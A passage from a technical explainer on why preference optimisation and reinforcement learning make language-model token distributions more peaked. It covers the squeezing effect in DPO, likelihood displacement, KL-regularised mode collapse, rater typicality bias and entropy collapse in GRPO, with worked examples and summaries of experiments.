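They illustrated this with a toy classifier that had 50 classes and a random input. Classes 5 to 11 started with fairly high probabilities, and class 11 had the highest. Pushing down class 11 moved its probability to classes 6, 9 and 10 and left the rest almost unchanged. Pushing down class 42, which started at about 0.00001, sharply raised class 11 and lowered every other class, including those that had been likely. The pattern was clearer with 1,000 classes. They expect the effect to matter even at small learning rates, partly because real vocabularies are much larger.

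For steering, the log-odds gap is the more useful quantity. Each push on an unlikely token widens the gap between the top token and any third token $i$ by $s\,(p_{\text{top}} - p_i)$. This increase is close to zero in a nearly flat distribution and close to $s$ in a very peaked one, so the same push widens the gaps more when the distribution is already peaked.

### A worked example

Take four tokens, A to D, with probabilities of 0.60, 0.30, 0.09 and 0.01, and a step size of 1. (This is far larger than a real training step, but it makes the changes visible.) The table shows the distribution after a single push on each token:

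| Token pushed down | A | B | C | D | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.600 | 0.300 | 0.090 | 0.010 | 0.93 |
| A | 0.439 | 0.442 | 0.108 | 0.011 | 1.01 |
| B | 0.809 | 0.110 | 0.073 | 0.007 | 0.64 |
| C | 0.708 | 0.262 | 0.023 | 0.007 | 0.72 |
| D | 0.683 | 0.253 | 0.062 | 0.002 | 0.79 |

Pushing down D raises A's probability by 0.083. Nearly all of that increase comes from B and C, because D's probability was only 0.01 to begin with. The training example pushes on neither A nor B, but it widens the log-odds gap between them from 0.69 to 0.99 nats, so steering the model from A to B later would require a larger bonus.

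Pushing down A has the opposite effect. All three other tokens gain, B narrowly overtakes A, and entropy rises.

The row for B shows the largest fall in entropy, because B has much more probability to lose and most of it goes to A. A rejected token therefore doesn't have to be rare to sharpen the distribution, as long as it isn't the likeliest token. The squeezing effect is usually summarised as getting worse as the rejected token gets less likely. That is true for bystanders such as C, which falls to 0.062 when D is pushed down but only to 0.073 when B is.

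### Why it matters who wrote the rejected answer

Off-policy rejected answers come from other sources, so they sometimes contain unlikely tokens like D. In on-policy training, the rejected token is A more often than any other token, because the model gives A the highest probability. Pushing A down flattens the distribution, which offsets the sharpening from pushing down the other tokens.

If the model draws the rejected token from its own distribution, the increases and decreases in each token's logit cancel on average, to first order. Token $i$ is the rejected token with probability $p_i$, so the average change in its logit is $s\,(p_i - p_i) = 0$. If the rejected token comes from another writer with distribution $q$, the average change is $s\,(p_i - q_i)$. Every step then raises, on average, the logits of tokens that the model already favours more than the other writer does.

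With a step size of 1, the cancellation is incomplete. Pushing down tokens in proportion to the model's own probabilities would leave an average entropy of 0.87 nats in the example, compared with 0.79 when the push is always on D. The remaining entropy loss shrinks with the square of the step size, so it should be very small in practice. This calculation leaves out the preference labels. Real on-policy training penalises the worse of two answers rather than a random one, so the average push isn't zero. It can sharpen or flatten the distribution, depending on which tokens the worse answers contain.

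DPO multiplies both pushes by $\beta(1-a)$, where $a$ starts at 0.5 and approaches 1 as the model separates the two answers. This should limit the damage from rejected answers that are already unlikely, but *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2025) argues that the pushes weaken too late. With β = 0.1, the log-odds between the two answers must shift by about 14 nats before the pushes fall to 40% of their initial strength, and by about 46 nats before they fall to 2%. By then the rejected answer may have been very unlikely for much of the training.

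### When the chosen answer cancels the push

The calculation so far omits the other half of DPO, which pushes the chosen answer up and subtracts $s\,p_i$ from every other logit. If the chosen and rejected tokens follow exactly the same text, the $s\,p_i$ terms from the two halves cancel. The chosen token's logit rises by $s$, the rejected token's falls by $s$, and no other logit changes. In the four-token example, choosing C over D lowers A's probability from 0.60 to 0.52 and raises entropy to 1.04 nats, so no squeezing occurs.

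In practice, the two answers share a context only at the start. If one begins "I think" and the other "I don't believe", the model predicts the rest of each from different contexts, so the push on one answer no longer offsets the push on the other. Ren and Sutherland expect squeezing to dominate when the contexts are dissimilar, but they leave a full analysis of how the pushes interact to later work.

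In the doctoral thesis *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, Ren (2025) tested whether the effect could build up over whole sequences. Ren used a tiny model with a 16-token vocabulary that predicts each token from the one before it. The chosen and rejected sequences were random and equally long. Training on the chosen sequences alone made the model's distributions flatter, while training on both made them noticeably more peaked. Ren concludes that raising the probability of chosen tokens spreads probability over many tokens, while lowering the probability of rejected tokens repeatedly moves it to the same few.

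The test shows that paired pushes can sharpen a distribution, but it is weaker evidence that squeezing is the reason. The chosen and rejected sequences are both random, so the pushes on each context cancel on average and the logits drift at random. Random drift also spreads logits apart and makes distributions more peaked. Training on chosen sequences alone does not have this problem, because it keeps pulling the model back towards the flat distribution that generated them.

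The proof covers a single training step and assumes that only the output layer, which turns the network's internal features into logits, changes. In a real training run the features change too, and an update in one context affects predictions in others. Ren argues that features change slowly enough during fine-tuning for the approximation to be useful, but is less sure that it holds when they change substantially.

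### Experiments on Pythia and Qwen1.5

Ren and Sutherland tested whether language models behave this way by training Pythia models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters and Qwen1.5 models with 0.5 and 1.8 billion. They used 5,000 random examples from each of two preference datasets, Anthropic-HH and UltraFeedback.

For 500 of the training prompts, they repeatedly measured the log-likelihood of probe responses during training. These included the chosen and rejected answers, ChatGPT's rephrasings of both, good answers to other prompts, unrelated English sentences, and strings of random or shuffled words. Training never directly targets the likelihood of these random or shuffled strings, so if it falls quickly, the cause must affect the whole distribution.

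During SFT, the chosen answer became steadily more likely, while similar responses rose at first and then declined. During DPO, the gap between chosen and rejected answers kept growing, as the loss requires, but both became less likely, in some runs after a brief rise. The chosen answer fell more slowly than its rephrasings, while the rejected answer fell faster than its own. Gibberish also lost likelihood much faster under DPO than under SFT at the same learning rate.

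Ren and Sutherland found where the missing probability went by tracking the most likely token at each position. The total log-likelihood of these tokens rose from −113 to −63 over eight passes through the DPO data. The chosen answer's log-likelihood had risen less during SFT, from −130 to −90, even though SFT trains on that answer directly. If the answers averaged 100 tokens, a length assumed here for illustration, the typical probability of the top token would have risen from 0.32 to 0.53.

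They call this the greedy response, but it is not what greedy decoding would produce. Ren points out that each token is the model's top choice given the dataset's chosen answer up to that point, rather than its own earlier choices, so the sequence may be ungrammatical. The measurement is best read as how peaked the distributions are along the chosen text. The branching factor in the previous section describes text that the models wrote themselves, so the two measurements are not interchangeable. Ren also found that the top tokens became more probable after strings of random words, so the sharpening extended to contexts that were nothing like the training answers.

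Another comparison varied the amount of SFT before DPO. The longer a model had trained with SFT, the faster its probe responses lost likelihood once DPO began. The theory predicts this, because SFT on chosen answers makes the distribution more peaked and leaves the rejected answers less likely. Since SFT changes how much DPO sharpens the model, one cannot simply add the entropy losses from the two stages.

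### Making rejected answers likelier before DPO

If probability concentrates on the top tokens because DPO pushes down unlikely answers, making those answers likelier first should help. Ren and Sutherland tested this by running SFT on both the chosen and rejected answers before ordinary DPO. In Qwen1.5-1.8B, the log-likelihood of the top tokens then dropped sharply at the start of DPO, because the rejected answers were now near the peak. At the end of DPO, it was still well below that of the standard model.

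They also asked two AI judges to compare the models' answers to 1,000 test questions from Anthropic-HH. The table gives the share of comparisons that the model with the extra SFT data won:

| Passes of DPO | GPT-3.5 Turbo as judge | Claude 3 Haiku as judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47.3% | 46.8% |
| 2 | 65.2% | 51.5% |
| 4 | 69.3% | 60.5% |
| 6 | 66.7% | 54.3% |

Before DPO the model was slightly worse, as expected after training on bad answers. After DPO it was better, but the judges disagree about how much, and Claude's 51.5% is too close to 50% to show an improvement. The extra data also doubled the number of SFT examples, so more training could explain part of the improvement. The method is risky if the rejected answers are harmful rather than just slightly worse, and in that case Ren suggests using a variety of acceptable alternative answers in SFT instead.

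*Gradient-Gated DPO* (Mouiche and Bahi, 2026) later repeated the experiment on Pythia-410M with 5,000 pairs from Anthropic-HH, with less encouraging results. Ordinary DPO again lowered the likelihood of both the chosen and rejected answers and raised that of the top tokens, but only by 5.85 nats, compared with 50 in the original experiment. SFT on rejected answers did not stop the likelihood of the chosen answers from falling. It reduced the fall in the likelihood of unrelated responses by about a quarter, but left a much smaller gap between chosen and rejected answers.

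### Damping the push directly

Mouiche and Bahi propose weakening the push on a rejected answer once that answer becomes unlikely. Their method computes the geometric mean of the probabilities of the answer's tokens and converts it into a multiplier between 0 and 1. With their default settings, the multiplier is 0.99 for a mean of 0.2, 0.5 for a mean of 0.1, and less than 0.01 as the mean approaches zero. The multiplier scales the rejected answer's term inside the DPO loss. These were the changes in log-likelihood on Pythia-410M, in nats:

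| Method | Gap between chosen and rejected | Chosen answers | Unrelated responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | +14.45 | −11.90 | −27.55 |
| SFT on both answers, then DPO | +8.86 | −12.20 | −20.27 |
| IPO | +8.48 | −0.95 | −7.82 |
| DPO with the multiplier | +8.48 | +1.17 | −1.42 |

IPO is a variant of DPO that aims for a fixed gap between the answers instead of an ever larger one. It also avoided most of the decline, so much of the difference between DPO and the new method could reflect a smaller gap. But although IPO ended with the same gap as the new method, it lowered the probability of unrelated responses by more than five times as much. Both the size of the gap and the way training achieves it therefore seem to matter.

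This is some of the better evidence that pushing down unlikely answers causes the wider decline, because the method specifically weakens those pushes. It isn't a clean test, because shrinking the rejected term also reduces the margin the loss computes between the two answers. This keeps the upward push on the chosen answer strong for longer, which may explain some of the recovery in chosen answers.

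Zhang and colleagues use a similar multiplier for models that take both images and text. On COCO, a benchmark for describing photographs, their version of DPO scored 142.6 on a measure of agreement with human captions, compared with 136.9 for ordinary DPO and 136.5 for SFT alone. Their full method also changes the SFT stage and favours rejected answers from the current model, so this result does not isolate the multiplier's effect.

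Training can also minimise the same loss in a different way. In *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization*, Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026) extended the one-step proof to all tokens at once. They found that downward pushes move the probabilities fastest in the directions where the loss curves most steeply. Their remedy computes each update after slightly shifting the output layer's weights, which penalises steep curvature and adds little computation. In a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model trained on preferences between summaries, this stopped the most likely responses from gaining probability and made the chosen ones more likely.

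### Likelihood displacement is a different effect

The squeezing effect can cause likelihood displacement, in which chosen answers become less likely on average even though the preference loss falls. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) introduced the term. Luo and colleagues treat the two terms as synonyms, but likelihood displacement can have other causes, and its definition does not specify where the lost probability goes.

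Razin and colleagues produced displacement in a setting where the one-step proof rules out squeezing. They trained models on one prompt with one-word answers, so the chosen and rejected tokens always had the same context. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" over "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, averaged over ten runs, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most. If the model's features had been fixed, the probability of "No" would have had to rise. In Llama-3-8B, training to prefer "Yes" over "No" lowered the probability of "Yes" from 0.99 to 0.03, but this was mostly harmless because variants such as "yes" took its place.

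The explanation lies in the features that the proof holds fixed. Each token has its own vector in the output layer, and its logit measures how well that vector matches the network's hidden state. DPO shifts the hidden state in the direction of the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's vector, and whichever tokens lie furthest in that direction gain most. As a made-up illustration, put "Yes" at +1 on a scale of agreement, "No" at −1 and "Never" at −2. The difference between "No" and "Never" is +1, so preferring "No" moves the hidden state towards agreement. This raises the logit of "Yes" and lowers that of "No", though it lowers "Never" even more. (Training also changes the token vectors themselves, which can offset this.)

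Displacement doesn't necessarily make a distribution more peaked. Squeezing favours whichever token was already likeliest, whereas in the Llama example the token that started with 99% of the probability lost nearly all of it. Entropy could well rise, depending on how many variants share the lost probability. A fall in the likelihood of chosen answers is therefore not evidence of sharpening unless researchers also measure the entropy or, as Ren and Sutherland did, the top tokens.

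On-policy data does not prevent displacement either. Razin and colleagues used Llama-3-8B-Instruct to generate two answers to each unsafe request in a set, then trained the model with DPO to prefer refusals. Its refusal rate on those requests fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. For more than 70% of the prompts, both answers were refusals, so training was lowering the probability of one refusal in favour of a very similar one.

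To find the pairs that cause this, they scored each pair by how similar the hidden states of its chosen and rejected answers were, then trained models on groups of 512 pairs with different scores. Chosen answers lost more likelihood in groups with higher scores and gained likelihood in the groups with the lowest scores. Two simpler measures, the amount of editing needed to turn one answer into the other and the similarity of their final hidden states, did not predict the losses. Training only on the 5% of refusal pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores prevented the fall in refusals.

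### Extending the analysis to reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning on checkable rewards also lowers the probability of some answers. In GRPO, a widely used algorithm, the model writes several answers to each question, and training raises the probability of those that beat the group's average reward and lowers that of the rest. Huo, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *SPS* that the squeezing effect also occurs here and can trigger the entropy collapse that other researchers have seen in this kind of training.

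Their direct evidence is limited. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and tracked the share of a mathematics contest's problems that it solved at least once in 128 attempts. This share did not rise steadily with more training, whether they used 3,000, 5,000 or 10,000 questions. The same result would appear if the model had stopped finding new solutions, but it does not show that squeezing was the reason. GRPO also trains on the model's own answers, where downward pushes should do the least sharpening.

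Huo and colleagues then alternated GRPO with phases in which the model imitates selected earlier answers of its own, with extra weight on unlikely ones. On the BRUMO mathematics contest, this raised the share of problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B solved within 128 attempts by 10 percentage points, to 63.3%. Imitating unlikely answers would broaden almost any narrow distribution, whatever the cause, so this result is stronger evidence that the method works than that their explanation of the narrowing is correct.

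Ren describes a related problem in GRPO that looks more like displacement. Wrong answers often contain correct steps, and GRPO penalises those steps along with the mistake. One wrong answer, for example, correctly listed all the primes below 30 but left one out of the final set. In a test on 40 mathematics questions, a single update that ignored the wrong answers raised the probability of correct answers more, on most questions, than one that included them.

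Ignoring wrong answers throughout training lowered the average score of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on five mathematics benchmarks from 41.1 to 39.8. Ren and collaborators instead weakened the penalty only on those wrong-answer tokens that closely resembled tokens in correct answers, judged by their hidden states and the model's predictions. This improved average scores by 0.8 to 2.4 points in five training runs on models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters.

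## What else sharpens the distribution, and is squeezing the main cause?

Squeezing is one of several causes of peaked distributions, and probably not the largest. It happens only when training directly lowers the probability of particular answers, so it cannot explain the entropy that models lose during SFT. Within preference optimisation, two other things could also explain the peaks. The reward objective often has a narrow optimum, and people who rate answers tend to prefer familiar text. Reinforcement learning on checkable rewards also lowers entropy, but it seems to do so mostly by raising the probability of correct answers.

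### The optimum of reward training

Preference optimisation with a reward model trades reward against a KL penalty. For a single prompt, it maximises

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) - \beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

where $y$ runs over whole answers, $r$ is the reward and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the starting model. To derive the optimum that the first section gave, define the distribution

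$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

Solving this for the reward gives $r(y) = \beta \ln \frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)} + \beta \ln Z$. After substitution into the objective, the $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ terms cancel and leave

$$J(\pi) = \beta \ln Z - \beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

$Z$ doesn't depend on $\pi$, and the KL divergence is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the optimum is $\pi^*$. DPO aims at the same distribution. For any two answers A and B,

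$$\ln\frac{\pi^*(A)}{\pi^*(B)} = \ln\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(B)} + \frac{r(A) - r(B)}{\beta}$$

Suppose that these are the only two answers and that A's reward is higher by 0.1. The table shows A's probability at the optimum:

| β | If A starts at 50% | If A starts at 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52.5% | 21.6% |
| 0.1 | 73.1% | 40.5% |
| 0.01 | 99.995% | 99.98% |
| 0.001 | almost exactly 100% | almost exactly 100% |

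At β = 0.001, the reward difference multiplies the odds by $e^{100}$, or about 2.7 × 10⁴³. Reward training can also flatten a distribution before sharpening it. In the right-hand column, entropy is highest at β ≈ 0.07, where A's reward advantage exactly offsets its lower starting probability.

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, argue that this optimum is often narrow by construction. Mode collapse means that a model keeps writing only one or a few of the many good answers available. The paper describes 0.001 as a commonly used β, and at that value even a tiny difference in reward almost entirely determines which answers the model gives. Perfect optimisation with unlimited compute would therefore still produce a narrow model. Replacing the usual penalty with forward KL doesn't solve the problem under these settings.

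Without a KL penalty, the pressure to sharpen the distribution is stronger. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, observe that maximising reward alone unavoidably collapses the distribution. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also traces the pressure to the expected reward, and the KL penalty counteracts this pressure without removing it. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) includes a proof that the penalty prevents collapse, but only in the sense that every answer the starting model could write keeps a probability above zero. A probability of 10⁻⁴³ meets that condition, yet nobody will ever sample such an answer.

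When two answers earn the same reward, the last term in the equation is zero, so the answers keep their original odds relative to each other, however low the penalty β is. If the base model writes one correct solution 99 times as often as another, ideal training keeps the ratio at 99 to 1.

GX-Chen and colleagues tested the equal-reward case by training Qwen2.5-3B to output a random integer, either 1 or 2, with the same reward for both. Across a range of β values and random seeds, all but one run collapsed onto a single number. In most of those runs, that number was 1, which was already more likely under the base model.

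The optimum can't fully explain this result, because it keeps the base model's odds, so no run should have ended up writing only 2. Chance during training is a likely reason. If we push up a token sampled from the model's own distribution in the previous section's four-token example, regardless of quality and with a step size of 1, the logits don't change on average, but the average entropy falls from 0.93 to 0.84 nats. The drop per step is far smaller at realistic step sizes, but it can accumulate over many steps, and once a model has almost stopped writing 2, training has few chances to make 2 more likely again.

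Their remedy gives each rarer good answer a bonus equal to β times the log-odds gap between it and the most likely good answer. This makes all good answers equally likely at the optimum. With this change, the model learned to write 1 and 2 about equally often in many runs.

Real training may stop well short of the optimum. When GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on general chat prompts with a reward model, GRPO lowered a measure of semantic diversity by only about 12%, from 0.220 to 0.193. The number of distinct kinds of answer hardly changed, going from 4.01 to 3.96. The formula gives the direction and end point of training, but it doesn't reliably predict how peaked a particular finished model will be.

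### Raters who prefer familiar text

Preference data could sharpen a model even if two answers were equally good. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, propose that raters favour text that is familiar and easy to process, which they call typicality bias. They use the base model's own log-probability as a measure of how typical an answer is, and write the reward as

$$r(y) = r_{\mathrm{true}}(y) + \alpha \ln \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)$$

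where $r_{\mathrm{true}}$ is the answer's real usefulness and α is the strength of the bias. (They also include a noise term, which cancels.) Putting this reward into the optimum gives

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)^{1+\alpha/\beta}\; e^{r_{\mathrm{true}}(y)/\beta}$$

Among equally useful answers, only the power matters. Any positive α makes the power greater than one, which has the same effect as sampling whole answers at a temperature of $\beta/(\alpha+\beta)$. The bias therefore acts as a tiebreaker and should matter most for jokes, stories and other tasks with many acceptable answers.

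To estimate α, they used HelpSteer, a dataset with separate ratings for correctness and helpfulness. They selected 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, and tested whether the more typical answer got the higher helpfulness rating. α was 0.57 ± 0.07 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 ± 0.07 with GLM 4.5. Raising an answer's relative typicality from one standard deviation below average to one above increased its chance of getting the higher helpfulness rating by 17 to 19 percentage points. On four other preference datasets, five base models gave the preferred answer a higher likelihood 54% to 62% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

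This is good evidence that raters' choices correlate with typicality, but weaker evidence that raters have a bias toward typical text. Two equally correct answers can differ in clarity or relevance, and a base model will probably give the clearer one a higher likelihood. Raters who choose it may be doing so because it is the better answer. In UltraFeedback, one of the four other datasets, GPT-4 supplied the labels instead of people.

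A mismatch in units also greatly affects the size of the predicted sharpening. The estimate of α uses the average log-probability per token, but the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer. With α = 0.57 and β = 0.1 taken at face value, the power is 6.7, and an answer that starts out twice as likely as an equally good one ends up about 104 times as likely. For answers of 100 tokens, however, the matching α is 0.0057, so the power is only 1.06 and the factor of two barely changes. Lowering β to 0.001 would bring the power back to 6.7. Typicality bias could therefore have a strong or negligible effect, depending on the penalty and the length of the answers.

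The bias also can't explain losses before preference training begins. Zhang, Yu and colleagues found that the diversity of poems from the 70-billion-parameter version of Tülu 3 fell from 45.4% in the base model to 20.8% after SFT and 10.8% after DPO. The drop at DPO fits their theory, but SFT involves no ratings, and the drop there was more than twice as large in percentage points, though similar in relative terms (54% at SFT and 48% at DPO). The 8-billion-parameter version hardly lost any diversity in Liu's test on TruthfulQA, so the task and the measure matter as well.

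### Predictable example answers

The result by Zucchet and Linderman implies that SFT makes a model about as predictable as its training answers. The number of sources those answers come from has very little effect on average token entropy, so using many sources would not by itself prevent peaked distributions.

If $k$ sources supply the answers, the entropy of a whole answer is at most the average entropy within a source plus $\ln k$, because the only extra uncertainty is which source wrote it. With two sources, mixing adds at most 0.69 nats, or less than 0.007 nats per token over a 100-token answer. Most of this probably comes in the first few words, since the style of the opening soon reveals the source. More sources can make complete answers much more varied, but average token entropy is high only if each source is unpredictable by itself.

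The Olmo 3 results fit this distinction. The Think model, whose SFT answers came from QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, lost diversity on all 15 tasks. After SFT it kept 36% of the base model's diversity on GSM8K, where one solution method tends to dominate, but 54% on harder geometry problems. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* attributes the loss to how similar the SFT answers were, since the training prompts overlapped little with most of the test tasks. These figures describe the model's whole answers, so they don't show how far token entropy fell.

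Teacher models can also pass on sharpening from their own post-training. DeepSeek-R1 was trained with reinforcement learning, and a student that imitates its answers during SFT will learn some of the sharpening this caused. A stage-by-stage comparison then attributes all of the sharpening to the student's SFT, even if preference optimisation or reinforcement learning first caused it in the teacher.

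### Entropy collapse in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning on checkable rewards often lowers entropy very quickly. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, found that the average token entropy $H$ and the model's performance $R$ follow the relation

$$R = -a\,e^{H} + b$$

with fitted constants $a$ and $b$. Since $e^H$ is the branching factor, performance rises in a straight line as the branching factor falls. It reaches its ceiling, $b - a$, when the entropy is zero and the model has no choices left.

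The relation comes from runs on eleven models in four families, with no KL penalty. According to a June 2025 summary of the paper, the first 200 steps, about a twelfth of the training, removed 73% of the entropy and produced 76% of the eventual performance gain. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports a smaller example, in which a search agent's entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps.

Cui and colleagues explain the fall with a covariance. If a small training step changes each logit by $\Delta u_i$, the entropy changes by approximately

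$$\Delta H \approx -\mathrm{Cov}_p(\ln p_i,\ \Delta u_i)$$

where each token counts in proportion to its probability. Entropy falls when the tokens that gain most are those that were already likely. In this kind of reinforcement learning, a token's logit rises in proportion to its advantage, which measures how much better than average the resulting answers are. A model that is already fairly good tends to give high probabilities to tokens that lead to correct answers, so the covariance is usually positive. Measurements during training confirmed that it mostly stayed positive. (The same identity covers squeezing, where a push on an unlikely token raises the logits of likely tokens most.)

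The relation describes runs in which nobody tried to control entropy, and better performance doesn't require losing entropy. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (Jin, Gao and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics problems with GRPO. Ordinary GRPO gave an average score of 45.0 on five mathematics benchmarks, with entropy of 0.018 nats. Adding a bonus that kept entropy from collapsing gave an average of 45.4, with entropy of 0.31 nats. Entropy can also rise out of control, which *Quantile Advantage Estimation* (2025) calls entropy explosion.

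They also separated the upward and downward pushes, which makes this the most useful experiment for judging the squeezing effect in reinforcement learning. GRPO normally stops pushing a token down once its probability has fallen by 20% since the model sampled it. The untrained model scored 20.4 and had an entropy of about 0.37 nats. The table shows what happened after training:

| Training | Entropy (nats) | Average score |
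|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GRPO | 0.018 | 45.0 |
| Upward pushes only | 0.015 | 42.3 |
| Downward pushes only | 0.884 | 42.7 |
| Downward pushes stop after a 28% fall | 0.016 | 43.9 |
| Downward pushes stop after a 12% fall | 0.047 | 42.2 |

Training with only downward pushes more than doubled the entropy and still produced about 90% of the score improvement. If squeezing were the main cause of entropy collapse here, the distribution should have become more peaked. The result counts against Huo and colleagues' explanation for GRPO, but it is consistent with Ren and Sutherland's claim that squeezing is milder when a model trains on its own answers.

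The last two rows show something closer to squeezing. Loosening the limit on how far training can push tokens down lowered entropy slightly, while tightening it raised entropy. Jin and colleagues attribute this to already unlikely tokens, which keep losing probability when the limit is looser. So pushing tokens down probably sharpens the tail somewhat, but much less than pushing tokens up sharpens the distribution overall.

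Their explanation for the main result is that a model samples likely tokens most often, so rewards mostly raise the probability of likely tokens and penalties mostly lower it. That cannot be enough, because updates on tokens sampled from the model's own distribution cancel on average, to first order. The covariance partly explains why rewards lower entropy, since correct answers contain more of the likely tokens. It is less clear why penalties raise entropy so much.

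*Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (Tomihari, 2026) describes how making a token more likely in one context also tends to make it more likely in others. This happens because a model's hidden states point in similar directions even for unrelated text, with an average cosine similarity of 0.61 in Pythia-2.8B and 0.66 in Qwen2.5-3B. Since the rewarded tokens come from the model's own samples, the effect reinforces what the model already prefers.

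### Does tuning only select what the base model already has?

Yang and colleagues suggest that tuning mainly changes how an answer begins, whereas all the explanations so far treat sharpening as a change in the model's probabilities. On this view, the base model already continues some openings, such as "Sure", in predictable ways, and tuning makes those openings likely.

In a test of this, the base model Llama-3-70B wrote answers, but whenever its most likely token had a low probability, the much smaller Llama-3-8B-Instruct supplied one word. Most of these words came early in the answer, and the branching factor fell quickly afterwards. A few words from a tuned model were enough to make the base model's continuation more predictable, with no change to its weights.

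The size of the effect is hard to judge. The nudges occur where the base model is unusually uncertain, so its uncertainty would probably fall at the next tokens anyway. The branching factor also declines along most answers without nudges. A fairer comparison would replace each nudge with a word that the base model samples at the same point.

In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2024) compared base and tuned models token by token. They generated answers to 1,000 prompts with a tuned Llama 2 model using greedy decoding, then checked how the base model ranked each token given the same preceding text. The base model ranked 77.7% of the tokens first and 92.2% in its top three. Tokens outside the top three mostly related to style or safety, such as "However", "Thank" and "sorry", while the facts in an answer usually came from tokens that both models ranked first.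 The models also differed less later in the answer. Results were similar for two other pairs of models in which the tuned model had only SFT.

These figures support the claim that tuned models mostly draw on what the base model learned, but they are weak evidence about entropy, because a ranking doesn't show how much probability the top token has. In the example from the first section, "all" is the top token at both 44% and 95%, so Lin and colleagues would count it as unshifted. Tuning could double every logit, which would sharpen the distribution, without changing any token's rank.

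Other experiments suggest that tuning changes predictions beyond the opening words. As earlier sections described, SFT lowered entropy even on pretraining text, and DPO sharpened predictions after random words. Tuned models also kept a much lower branching factor than base models when random tokens replaced the start of an answer. If a stock opening fully explained the gap, removing it should have closed most of it, at least until the model wrote another one.

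Selection and sharpening may be partly the same process. Suppose a base model starts half its answers with "Sure" and half with "Well". After "Sure" it always continues the same way, and after "Well" it chooses evenly among ten continuations. If training squares the probability of each whole answer, as typicality bias would with α = β, the share of answers that start with "Sure" rises from 50% to 91%, because each "Well" answer was less likely than the single "Sure" answer. Sharpening whole answers therefore favours openings that lead to predictable text.

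### What the stage measurements support

These explanations make different predictions about where entropy should disappear:

| Cause | Stage | What should make it stronger |
|---|---|---|
| Squeezing | Preference optimisation | Unlikely rejected answers, usually off-policy |
| Narrow reward optimum | Preference optimisation and reinforcement learning | Small β and unequal rewards |
| Typicality bias | Preference optimisation | Raters who favour familiar text, and small β |
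| Predictable examples | SFT | Uniform answers from predictable sources |
| Rewarding likely correct answers | Reinforcement learning on checkable rewards | On-policy training without entropy control |
| Selection of predictable openings | Any stage | Examples or rewards that favour a stock style |

The strongest evidence against squeezing as the main cause is that SFT removed more entropy than preference optimisation did in the RLHFlow models and OLMo 2 7B, and more diversity between answers in both the Think and Instruct versions of Olmo 3. Only predictable examples and the selection of openings can explain these losses. The two overlap, since examples in a uniform style would teach the model a stock opening.

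The source of the data also seems to matter, as the SFT explanation predicts. SFT on more varied answers restored some of the Instruct model's diversity without changing the type of loss.

Zephyr and OLMo 2 13B lost more entropy at DPO, as squeezing predicts. But a narrow optimum or typicality bias would also produce this result, so it can't distinguish between the three. The experiments in the previous section that weakened the pushes on unlikely rejected answers are better evidence for squeezing, though they have limits.

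DPO doesn't always reduce output diversity, either. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* reports that DPO slightly increased diversity in the Think model on three mathematics and programming tasks, and in the Instruct model on GSM8K. Squeezing must have been weak in those cases, or something else outweighed it.

The evidence from comparing on-policy and off-policy training is less clear. If squeezing is the main cause, ordinary DPO should leave a model more peaked than PPO, which trains on the model's own answers. In the RLHFlow models, the two ended equally peaked. A shared optimum for DPO and PPO would explain this better, provided that the rewards and penalties were comparable. Iterative DPO left the model less peaked, which fits the squeezing account because it trains on answers from a more recent version of the model. However, preference optimisation removed very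 little entropy in these models, so the methods had little room to differ.

Reinforcement learning on checkable rewards can greatly reduce diversity, even without raters or off-policy pairs. In the Instruct version of Olmo 3, this stage reduced diversity on GSM8K by 37% of the base model's total, the largest loss on any task from a stage other than SFT. In the Think version, the same method slightly increased diversity on most tasks. Neither run used a KL penalty, so the reward objective alone doesn't determine the outcome. The Instruct model also had more diversity left to lose than the Think model, which had little.

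Squeezing therefore seems to contribute to the sharpening during DPO, particularly when the rejected answers are unlikely, but predictable SFT data is better supported as the main cause in several of the open models. For models trained mostly by reinforcement learning, rewarding answers that are already likely is the stronger candidate. Researchers could measure squeezing's share more directly by running DPO twice from the same SFT checkpoint. The chosen answers and β would stay the same, but the rejected answers would be likely in one run and unlikely in the other. To isolate squeezing, researchers would need to compare the runs' token entropy at the same gap between chosen and rejected answers.

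## How hard must an intervention push to change the next token?

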